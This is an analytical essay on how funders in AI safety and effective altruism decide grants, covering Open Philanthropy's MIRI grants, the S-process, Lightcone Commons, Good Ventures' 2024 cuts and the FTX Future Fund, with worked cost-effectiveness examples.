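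Most reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another received very mixed reviews. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic.

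MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If that was true, the reviewers' opinions were weak evidence. But a funder can't accept this defence from every applicant with poor reviews, since a group making no progress could say the same thing.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 to recognise MIRI's early work on giving AI the right values and to allow for the possibility that it had misjudged the research. It also chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". Because the grant was partly a public statement, its size is a poor guide to how much good Open Philanthropy expected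 an extra dollar to do.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had turned down in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the change largely to one very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of the advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

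The new review covered a result that the 2016 panel had barely examined, MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The work was unpublished in 2016, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. The new review was therefore better evidence than the praise a funder can eventually find for even mediocre work by asking enough people. Still, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI mainly because of one person's judgement. That can be reasonable for a funder seeking rare, large successes, provided that the person is a good judge of long shots.

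### The S-process

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund builds this preference for enthusiasts into its software, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, draw their curves for the value of further funding, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each of them. The software then has the recommenders take turns giving money to whichever applicant they value most at that point. Mowshowitz (2026), who had served as a recommender four times, describes this turn-taking in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

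Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000. One applicant is a small lab with a strange idea for controlling AI, and the other stockpiles respirators. The table shows how much good Ana and Ben think each further $100,000 would do, in arbitrary units.

| Money to the applicant | Ana: lab | Ana: respirators | Ben: lab | Ben: respirators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
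| Second $100,000 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Third $100,000 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to the lab, and Ben gives $100,000 to the respirators. Ana values the next $100,000 at 4 for the lab and 6 for the respirators, so she gives it to the respirators, and Ben does the same with his. The lab receives $100,000 and the respirators $300,000, although Ben thinks the lab is worthless. The lab would get the same amount if Tallinn cut Ana's share to $100,000 and gave the rest to Ben. Ben has to persuade Ana to change her numbers or Tallinn to overrule her if he wants to stop the grant.

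The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that the fund intends this. The system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can ask the fund to mark it as one they publicly disown, but they can't block it. The fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute in 2024 and $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio in 2025, despite two such objections to each. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts and fund projects that the process did not recommend.

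This procedure works well when the worst outcome is wasted money. It is riskier when a project could do harm, because one recommender's misjudgment can get it funded. If 12 recommenders each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would want to fund it. Real recommenders discuss their disagreements, which should lower that risk, but Tallinn is the final safeguard.

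The process can also neglect projects that many recommenders like moderately but none strongly favors. The fund now addresses this with a simulated recommender whose valuations are the average of everyone else's. This simulated recommender directed about a tenth of the recommended money in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, it was the only recommender to support The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000). The human recommenders probably all preferred other projects, even though their average opinion of these three was high.

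### Averaging and regranting

Open Philanthropy averaged several people's proposed allocations when deciding grants to some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who each divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy hoped that averaging would make the grants depend less on one officer's quirks. It also admitted that it had not overseen these organisations as closely as it wanted to, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations.

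Open Philanthropy wanted individual judgement to count, so the committee did not use majority votes. With $400,000 to divide, Ana would give $100,000 to the lab and $300,000 to the respirators. Ben would give everything to the respirators. Averaging their allocations would give the lab $50,000, half of what it gets from the S-process.

Averaging the ratings instead of the allocations would leave the lab with nothing, because its first $100,000 averages 5 and even the fourth $100,000 for respirators averages 5.5. The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring system has the same effect. Its threshold is an average of 2.9, so a project that one manager rates +5 and another rates 0 fails with 2.5, while a project that both rate +3 passes.

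The committee also took over MIRI's grants, and in 2019 it recommended about $2.7 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020) announced a further $7.7 million and explained that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. Averaging did not prevent a large grant to a controversial organisation, but the average doesn't show how much the members agreed. Five members who all choose $7.7 million produce the same average as one who chooses $20 million and four who choose about $4.6 million.

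Regranting removes the need for agreement because a donor gives one person a budget to spend without a colleague's approval. The FTX Future Fund used this method, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with its speculation grants, which it often pays out before the main round ends. If a speculation grant exceeds the recommenders' final figure, the applicant keeps the larger amount. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had been awarded $480,000 this way, but the main process recommended only $32,000. That difference accounts for more than half of the $850,000 by which speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations that year.

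The next table applies each procedure to Ana's and Ben's opinions of the lab, with a total budget of $400,000. For the 50/40/10 rule, Ana is the programme officer and Ben is the leader, who sees no case for funding the lab.

| Procedure | Who can approve the grant | Who can block it | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | Tallinn, using the recommenders' valuations | Tallinn | $100,000 |
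| Regranting | Ana, within her own $200,000 | Nobody, unless the donor insists on a review | $100,000 |
| Averaged allocations | The committee jointly | No single member | $50,000 |
| 50/40/10 rule | Ben, who defers to Ana on the last tenth | Ben, except within that tenth if the grant passes basic checks | $40,000 |
| Averaged ratings | The evaluators jointly | Sceptics, if they score it low enough | Nothing |

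If Ben could imagine agreeing with Ana, the 50/40/10 rule would allow the full $100,000, but a leader who had to be convinced of every grant would still give nothing.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round strained the S-process. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider, even after an initial filter, and the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application, even if they spend no time in meetings. Mowshowitz regularly spends more than the expected time, sometimes several times as much, and still felt rushed.

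Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but opens it to many donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) explains that evaluators no longer have to look at every application or attend meetings, so they can stick to subjects they know. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and no cause has a separate track.

The platform also lets each donor make the final decision about their own money. Donors can choose projects directly instead of deferring to evaluators, and nobody can block another donor's grant. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours working out which evaluators to trust, or about 50 if they want to choose projects themselves.

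Donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million. The larger donor wants a project to receive $150,000, while the smaller donor would stop at $100,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the larger donor pays the remaining $50,000. Splitting the cost this way reduces the temptation to wait for somebody else to pay.

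Lightcone Commons has a form of regranting for urgent projects, in which a donor gives someone a budget for immediate grants, with as much or as little review as the donor wants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also allocates money to it, the $10,000 goes back into their budget. Someone whose choices nobody else supports will therefore run out of money unless the donor tops up the budget. This discourages careless grants, but it also rewards people for funding what they expect the evaluators to like, even when they think another project is better.

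Evaluators have a similar incentive. They earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $40,000 for $2 million of grants. This pays for a lot of difficult work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend projects that appeal to donors. Letting donors read the evaluators' debates should help, at least for those who take the time to do so.

When Habryka announced the platform's first round, which has since been decided, Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to contribute about $5 million. Moskovitz can now give on the advice of evaluators outside Coefficient as well as its own staff. If a Coefficient officer fails to persuade senior colleagues to fund an applicant, the applicant may still find a supporter on the platform.

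### The Harry Potter books

Evaluators who can recommend a grant don't always have the power to make it. In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The book is a fan novel by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist.

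The fund's managers had chosen their grants through independent votes and discussion. Some readers objected that there was too little evidence for the book grant. On cost alone, the grant was not absurd. A forum writer later used a rough price of $30,000 per new AI safety researcher, and at that price the books would have needed to bring roughly one extra person into the field. Olympiad winners are unusually talented, but many of them might have found the novel, which is free online, without the grant.

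*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019) explains that the managers could only recommend grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, still had to carry out due diligence, including checking that each grant fitted its charitable objectives. CEA did not approve the book grant or $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout record. The fund distributed $875,150 in that round, so CEA turned down about 5% of the money that the managers recommended. Anyone who reads only the original announcement could think that the fund paid for the books.

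A grant can have a high expected value and still fall outside what a charity may fund, so CEA's refusal is not good evidence that the books were a poor bet. Open Philanthropy worked under a similar legal constraint because, from 2015, most of its grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account at another organisation that could legally reject its recommendations. Lightcone Commons also reserves the right to refuse to process a grant through its non-profit, but the donor can still send the money directly.

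## Why did Good Ventures stop funding work its advisers rated highly?

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small causes it had funded on Open Philanthropy's advice. Its leaders said they had taken on more fields than they could engage with properly and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on.

Good Ventures wrote that the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its total giving would keep growing, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the cuts were no reflection on the value of the grantees' work. It admitted that it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities to do good. When Open Philanthropy spun off its criminal justice programme, it argued that the money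 could do more good elsewhere, but Good Ventures did not make that argument for these cuts.

### What Good Ventures dropped

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy listed the dropped causes in their announcements. Alexander Berger said Good Ventures would not fund research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. His staff had wanted to explore it as a new focus area. A reader replying to him on a public forum added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Berger told another reader that the farm animal budget would not shrink, so money from the dropped animal work would go to other animal work.

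The other organisation relevant to AI that lost funding was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. The reason was its work for the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to reason better and took an early interest in AI risk. As Habryka understood it, even a small amount of such work could disqualify an organisation.

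Open Philanthropy had evidence that LessWrong was good value. In 2020 it asked people doing promising work in its priority fields what had helped them get into that work. It weighted each answer by how much good it expected that person to do, then compared each programme's total with its cost.

| Programme | Cost per weighted point of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme | $9 |
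| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, including its online forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

These are past averages, so they don't show what another dollar would have achieved, and people may misremember what influenced them. But staff reached similar conclusions. Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote that LessWrong and its sister site for AI alignment research had been strongly positive and would probably remain so for some time. Habryka predicted that staff would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but not with Habryka's description of the change as huge.

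Open Philanthropy's staff had been less keen on the rest of Lightcone's work than on LessWrong. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) describes $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka says many staff still found the other work promising, but Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw its funding at least several months before Good Ventures' announcement. The donors' decision explains why LessWrong lost Open Philanthropy's support, but not all of Lightcone's losses.

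### Moskovitz's reasons

In a long exchange with Habryka and others below Berger's post, Dustin Moskovitz gave a much fuller explanation than Good Ventures had. He wrote that while he and Cari Tuna were expanding their giving, money had felt almost infinite and they had assumed everything else was too. He had since found that "energy, attention, stress, political influence" were "more finite than capital".

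He spent some energy on nearly every cause, and he found this harder when he lacked conviction. Funding national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, however, he still wasn't convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but there were more and more areas like this, and he had deferred to his advisers on them until it became too much.

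Moskovitz also felt that he could not pass responsibility for a grant to anyone else. One reader suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent fund, so that it could truthfully say it did not control the fund's choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. He said, for example, that many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

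Moskovitz's most serious reason was that he didn't trust his advisers' judgment enough. Habryka asked him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone reduced AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that he didn't have time, and added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." He had disagreed with the results of too many grants. He had first tried to remove only the grants he objected to, but he couldn't tell when a grant was made whether he would later regret it. The 50/40/10 rule had assumed that leaders could come to trust an officer by checking the grants they understood, but the many results Moskovitz had seen by then had reduced his trust.

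Readers mostly summed up these reasons as "PR risk", and Moskovitz was partly responsible for that. Habryka had guessed that the donors wanted to avoid work that could damage their reputations or was "weird" in ways that harmed them otherwise. Moskovitz called this "basically right" and said that the harm also extended to the effective altruism movement. For instance, research on digital minds could make people think that worries about AI were all about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back his agreement because readers had understood it to mean publicity alone, which he called an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He also explained that by reducing his "attack surface" he had meant attacks by effective altruists, who argued with him about every boundary he drew.

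Reputation was still one of his reasons. He wrote that he could not separate himself from responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". But a better press office, more delegation or different advisers would not have resolved his objection to the rationality community. He no longer wanted to be responsible for it "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value), so he was willing to lose some of the good his money could do.

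### Habryka's objection

Habryka argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted Lightcone, not simply chosen fewer priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority, but he said Good Ventures had excluded it for its methods, its associations and the conclusions that people around it might reach. Moskovitz more or less conceded the point when he replied that he had needed to use broad strokes because he could not get to know every grantee.

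Habryka feared that researchers would learn which conclusions were safe to reach. He said the people he knew who studied digital minds did so because they thought it mattered for how AI would turn out. Another participant gave the example of a developer who might offer an AI system something in return for revealing that it was misaligned, and would first need to know what, if anything, the system wanted. One sceptic answered that the system would suspect a trick. Another thought most questions about digital minds could wait until more advanced AI could help answer them. These are ordinary disagreements about research strategy, and a funder won't find out who is right if it excludes the subject because of how it sounds.

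Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

They also disagreed about whether strange work attracts or repels donors. Habryka credited it with drawing in Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and much of the money that did not come from Good Ventures. Moskovitz thought these donors would probably have come without Open Philanthropy's grants, and that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He objected to the rationalist habit of judging an idea separately from everything else its author believes, which he thought made room for people with fringe opinions. He did not want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. Habryka said the community was highly selective about whom it respected. Both offered only impressions, and it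 is hard to count people who might have donated but didn't.

Another reader pointed out that hostile press coverage had mostly concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, especially on AI risk. The possible exception was Wytham Abbey, a country house that effective altruists had used for conferences. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue but thought that less of this work would mean less bad press. Someone else wondered whether handing controversial causes to other donors would help, since those donors might be less careful about the movement's reputation than Moskovitz was.

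Habryka was not a neutral critic. His organisation had lost its funding, and he told Moskovitz that he thought the whole portfolio of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy was quite bad for the world. His argument about researchers censoring themselves is still strong, because it applies whenever one donor dominates a field, whatever that donor dislikes.

Some participants thought the withdrawal was healthy, because people who wholeheartedly believe in a project make better funders for it. Moskovitz told the rationalists to look for donors who shared their outlook. This is good advice in a field with several large donors, but when there is only one, that donor's departure can close good organisations before another arrives. One reader compared the cuts to a mass layoff, for which American law requires more notice because the dismissed workers will all be looking for similar jobs at once. Berger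 apologised to grantees for the surprise. A longer exit would have addressed much of the complaint without making Moskovitz pay indefinitely for work he didn't want to support.

### Pricing a donor's attention

The estimates in earlier sections count money and leave out the donor's time and trouble. A funder can include them by giving each a price:

*adjusted cost-effectiveness = expected good ÷ (grant + hours of the donor's attention × value of an hour + expected damage to other grants)*

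All three costs are in dollars. An hour of attention is worth the amount of money that would do as much good as that hour if spent on grants that just meet the funder's bar.

Suppose a $300,000 grant for research on digital minds is twice as cost-effective as the bar requires. It does as much good as $600,000 of grants at the bar, so it is worth making if its non-monetary downsides amount to less than $300,000. If the only downside is 10 hours of the donor's time, the donor should refuse the grant only if an hour is worth more than $30,000.

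That may be a reasonable price for an hour, though it sounds absurdly high. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year in grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. A donor who spent 1,000 hours a year on those grants would oversee $600,000 of them per hour. If another hour of thought made $600,000 of grants 5% better, that hour would be worth $30,000.

| Grant | Cost-effectiveness, as a multiple of the bar | Hours of attention | Refuse if an hour is worth more than |
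|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 2 | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 2 | 100 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 5 | 10 | $120,000 |
| $3 million | 2 | 10 | $300,000 |

This adjustment counts most against small grants, because a strange idea takes about as long to understand whether the grant is $300,000 or $3 million. According to Habryka, everything Good Ventures dropped came to less than $30 million a year. If those causes took 5% of its money but 30% of its leaders' attention, dropping them could have been right even though each grant looked excellent per dollar.

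Damage to other grants is much harder to estimate. Suppose the digital minds grant might cause a controversy that makes the whole $600 million portfolio 1% less effective for a year, a loss of $6 million. At a 2% chance of controversy, the expected damage is $120,000, and the donor should make the grant even after counting 10 hours of their own time at $10,000 an hour. At a 10% chance, it is $600,000, and the donor should refuse. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, so a donor who dislikes a grant can always name a risk high enough to rule it out.

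Staff can still check whether a donor applies these costs consistently. Refusing the $300,000 grant implies that the donor puts its non-monetary costs at more than $300,000. If the same donor approves an equally controversial and time-consuming grant of $1 million at 1.2 times the bar, that implies the donor puts them at less than $200,000. Either one of the decisions is wrong or the donor has a reason that isn't in the calculation. The hours spent on a grant are easier to check, because the donor's office can record them.

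Good Ventures published nothing that would let outsiders check this. Moskovitz said he had chosen to be "less legible" because each explanation gave people something else to argue with. Those arguments are a real burden, and he was visibly dealing with them as he wrote. But a funder can list the fields it has stopped funding without defending each choice, and other donors would then know where their money was needed.

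Part of Moskovitz's position was about responsibility, which a cost-effectiveness estimate can't capture. If he would refuse to support a community however much good it did, he is setting a limit on what he will fund. Donors are entitled to such limits, but it is better to state them as limits than to count them as downsides in the estimate, because staff can then look for another donor instead of trying to improve the estimate.

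### What a recommendation now means

According to Habryka, Good Ventures had almost never rejected an Open Philanthropy recommendation before. People could therefore treat the grants as a fair guide to what the staff thought was cost-effective. Berger warned in June 2024 that staff would need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' attention. Applicants rejected by Open Philanthropy could no longer tell whether the staff disliked their project or expected the donors to dislike it.

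Late in 2024, Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the grants his AI policy team recommended. In the discussion that followed, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this had little practical effect because good projects were scarcer than funding, and his team recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them.

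Habryka thought Good Ventures had helped to cause the shortage of good applications, because few people will start an organisation that the field's largest donor is known to avoid. If he was right, Muehlhauser could not use the shortage as evidence that the policy was harmless. They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka guessed that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, but didn't give a figure.

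Habryka also expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to become less accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong feelings, because staff can't disagree with their main donor for long. An officer who thinks a project is twice as good as the bar, but expects a refusal, might notice more of its weaknesses and rate it just below the bar. The records would then contain no disagreement, and the donor would never learn how much good the refusal had prevented. An officer could guard against this by writing down the estimate before asking who might fund the project.

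According to Muehlhauser, his colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. Good Ventures may therefore have overruled some advisers on a particular cause while agreeing with others.

### Who paid instead

Good Ventures hoped that other donors would fund some of the work it dropped. Suppose it moved $30 million a year from grants twice as good as the bar to grants exactly at the bar. If nobody else stepped in, the loss would equal $30 million a year of grants at the bar. If other donors replaced half the money with funds they would otherwise have spent on grants at the bar, the loss would fall to $15 million a year.

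On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy added an update below Berger's original post, saying that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about humanity's future. Open Philanthropy didn't say why the donors had changed their minds. It played down the practical importance of the change because it was by then working with more donors who could fund such projects.

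The field also has other funders now. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview Philanthropy and names AI welfare as one of Macroscopic Ventures' interests. These funders might have entered the field anyway, so their entry is only weak evidence that the withdrawal encouraged other donors.

The October update did not mention the rationality community, and Lightcone had a harder time. Its budget had already fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million, partly because the FTX Future Fund, another large supporter, had collapsed. Buterin and McCaleb had each given it $1 million in 2023, before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. When Habryka appealed to the public in late 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. It could not rely on Tallinn's fund to fill the gap. Many of the fund's recommenders were friends of Lightcone's staff and had to recuse themselves,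 and Tallinn was withholding half of any new award to recover money he had advanced for a legal settlement with FTX's estate.

Other donors kept Lightcone going. It spent about $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025 and raised almost exactly that much in donations. It then asked for $2 million for 2026 and said it would probably shut down if it could not raise $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* put the total raised at $1,457,155, so an organisation that Open Philanthropy's own survey had ranked above 80,000 Hours for value cleared its minimum by about $57,000. Fundraising also took time that Habryka and his colleagues could have spent on their work, and estimates of the harm done by a withdrawal usually leave this out.

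Moskovitz has since agreed to use Lightcone Commons, a platform built and run by Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding. He planned to give about $5 million through it. Donors can join or leave at any time and commit nothing in advance, so he can use it without answering for every project that other donors choose. His agreement to use it doesn't show that he would fund LessWrong again.

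Lightcone might have built such a platform sooner. Habryka told Moskovitz that the advisers themselves, Open Philanthropy's staff, had declined to support Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt to help new donors give, and had discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more donors, regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

Coefficient Giving is now looking for those donors itself, and in 2026 it hired Joe Huston to lead its work with other major philanthropists. In the 2024 exchange, Moskovitz said that his power over the organisation came from the lack of other money, and that he would happily leave its board. Habryka doubted this would be enough. He expected staff to keep protecting Good Ventures' reputation even when advising other donors, and thought a large new donor should hire some of them away and start a separate organisation.

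## What happens to grant standards when money arrives faster than it can be vetted?

When Good Ventures stopped funding some causes, the organisations working on them had to compete for less money. A new donor has the opposite effect, because funders that expect more money can fund proposals further down their lists, which lowers the funding bar. This is reasonable, since useful grants would otherwise go unmade. But a funder can make mistakes if money arrives faster than its staff can check proposals, or if it lowers its bar in expectation of money that never comes.

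### How money moves the bar

Where Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes as a rule of thumb that returns to funding are logarithmic (Berger 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). The total good a field does is then *k* × ln(*S*), where *S* is its funding and *k* reflects how many good projects it has. The next dollar does *k* ÷ *S* of good, so if funding doubles, the next dollar does half as much good.

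*S* includes money that other people have yet to give. Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar partly because it predicted that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks through his FTX Future Fund. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of the field's funding by more than half. Its own assets had also lost about half their value that year, partly because Meta's share price fell. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and resumed early in 2023 with a higher bar.

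A higher bar affects some programmes more than others. According to Berger, global health grants tend to be about equally good, so a small rise in the bar rules out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more, and some are so far above the bar that they would still clear it if it doubled.

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while its programme staff doubled, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money.

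A grant officer who is short of time rather than money should choose the grants that add the most good per hour of work, instead of the most good per dollar. For example, an unknown researcher might want $100,000 for a project that does five times as much good per dollar as the bar, the minimum for funding, while an established institute wants a $5 million renewal that does only 1.2 times as much. Each takes 40 hours to check. The researcher's project does as much good as $500,000 of grants at the bar, a gain of $400,000, or $10,000 per hour. The renewal gains $1 million, or $25,000 per hour, which rises to $100,000 per hour if the officer already knows the institute and needs only 10 hours. The officer should do the renewal first, although it does less than a quarter as much good per dollar. Plentiful money can therefore make it harder for a newcomer with an excellent small project to get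 attention.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched publicly at the end of February 2022. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The largest category was effective altruism, at $34 million, while about $30 million went to biorisk and recovery from catastrophe and $20 million to AI. The fund said in a public update that its main aim for the year was to test new ways of giving money away, and it compared three.

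| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31m | $26m | $73m |
| Average grant | $185,000 | $380,000 | $2.9m |
| Spent on AI | $11m | $5m | $5m |
| Spent on biorisk and recovery | $1m | $12m | $18m |

(Rounding accounts for the small differences from the totals above.)

The fund was most excited about regranting, which gave more than 100 people their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended $175,000 for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a job at a law firm.

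The fund's staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of these grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's 50/40/10 rule required leaders to agree with only half of an officer's grants. But the 80% figure is the fund's opinion of its own programme after less than four months, and it measures agreement, not results. The fund also reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but this leaves out the regrantors' time, so some of the saving came from shifting work to them.

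The open call attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Reviewing them took about twice as long as staff had hoped, largely because they kept debating borderline cases. They had wanted to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the promising applicants already worked in it or were in the effective altruism community. One reader pointed out that three weeks was very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. The fund had also encouraged projects that could grow enormously, intending them to start small and expand if they worked, but some applicants responded by asking for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once.

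The open call did better in biosecurity than its overall average would suggest. Through it, the fund found projects on protective equipment and sterilising air that staff might not otherwise have considered, and $12 million of the fund's biosecurity grants went to projects from the call.

Staff-led grants received the least scrutiny in the update but made up 55% of the money. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, both well known. A $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against many variants of COVID, accounted for a third of the fund's biosecurity money. The fund had expected other donors to pay for most of the best staff-led grants anyway, and it thought this had proved correct, so its best staff-led grants probably had little counterfactual impact.

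The fund made these grants before it had a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness, which it was still developing when it published the update. Vetting most of the money would have taken fairly little work, because 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the $132 million. At 40 hours per grant, one person could have checked those 41 in about a year, while checking all 262 as thoroughly would have taken more than six years. The quick screening was sensible because small grants can still do harm, but small grants didn't need the same analysis as large ones.

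The fund could also have learned a lot from its experiments later. It had partly randomised who received a regranting budget, and a reader suggested also approving some applications at random, or comparing projects that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. These methods would have needed several years of results, but FTX went bankrupt less than two months after the regranting trial was due to end.

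Some grantees had already made decisions based on money that never arrived or that they later had to return. Open Philanthropy helped some of them. A charity that is suddenly promised a large grant therefore also needs to vet its donor and ask what it would do if the second payment did not come.

### Did Bankman-Fried and the fund's staff disagree?

There is very little public information about this. Michael Lewis, who spent time with Bankman-Fried for the book *Going Infinite*, describes a philanthropy staff of four, led by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that was on pace to give away $300 million in 2022 and $1 billion in 2023, according to the forum summary *How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) recounts a scene from the book in which Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues spent two nights in a Bahamas penthouse discussing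 what to fund. Neither account mentions an argument over a grant.

Lewis describes a bitter dispute in 2018, when the whole management team and half the employees left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. That dispute was about how he ran the business, and the later criminal case against him concerned customers' money. Neither was about the Future Fund's priorities. The fund's staff may still have disagreed with him in private, since people who depend on a single donor have little reason to publish their complaints. But the available evidence does not support using the fund as an example of a donor overruling staff, or of staff restraining a donor.

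In July 2023, FTX's new managers sued Bankman-Fried and other former executives. Their complaint quotes a memo between his brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation about buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building a shelter there, so that effective altruists could survive a catastrophe that killed most people. Nobody bought the island, and the memo doesn't show that anyone responsible for grants thought the idea was cost-effective. The Future Fund was one part of the foundation, and its figures exclude the foundation's other activities, so the memo should not count against the fund's grants.

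### Wytham Abbey

In April 2022, Effective Ventures, the charity previously called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to use for workshops and conferences. The house dates from 1480 and cost just under £15 million, according to *Guy Raveh's quick takes*. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million, then worth about $23 million, to buy, renovate and run it. None of the money came from FTX.

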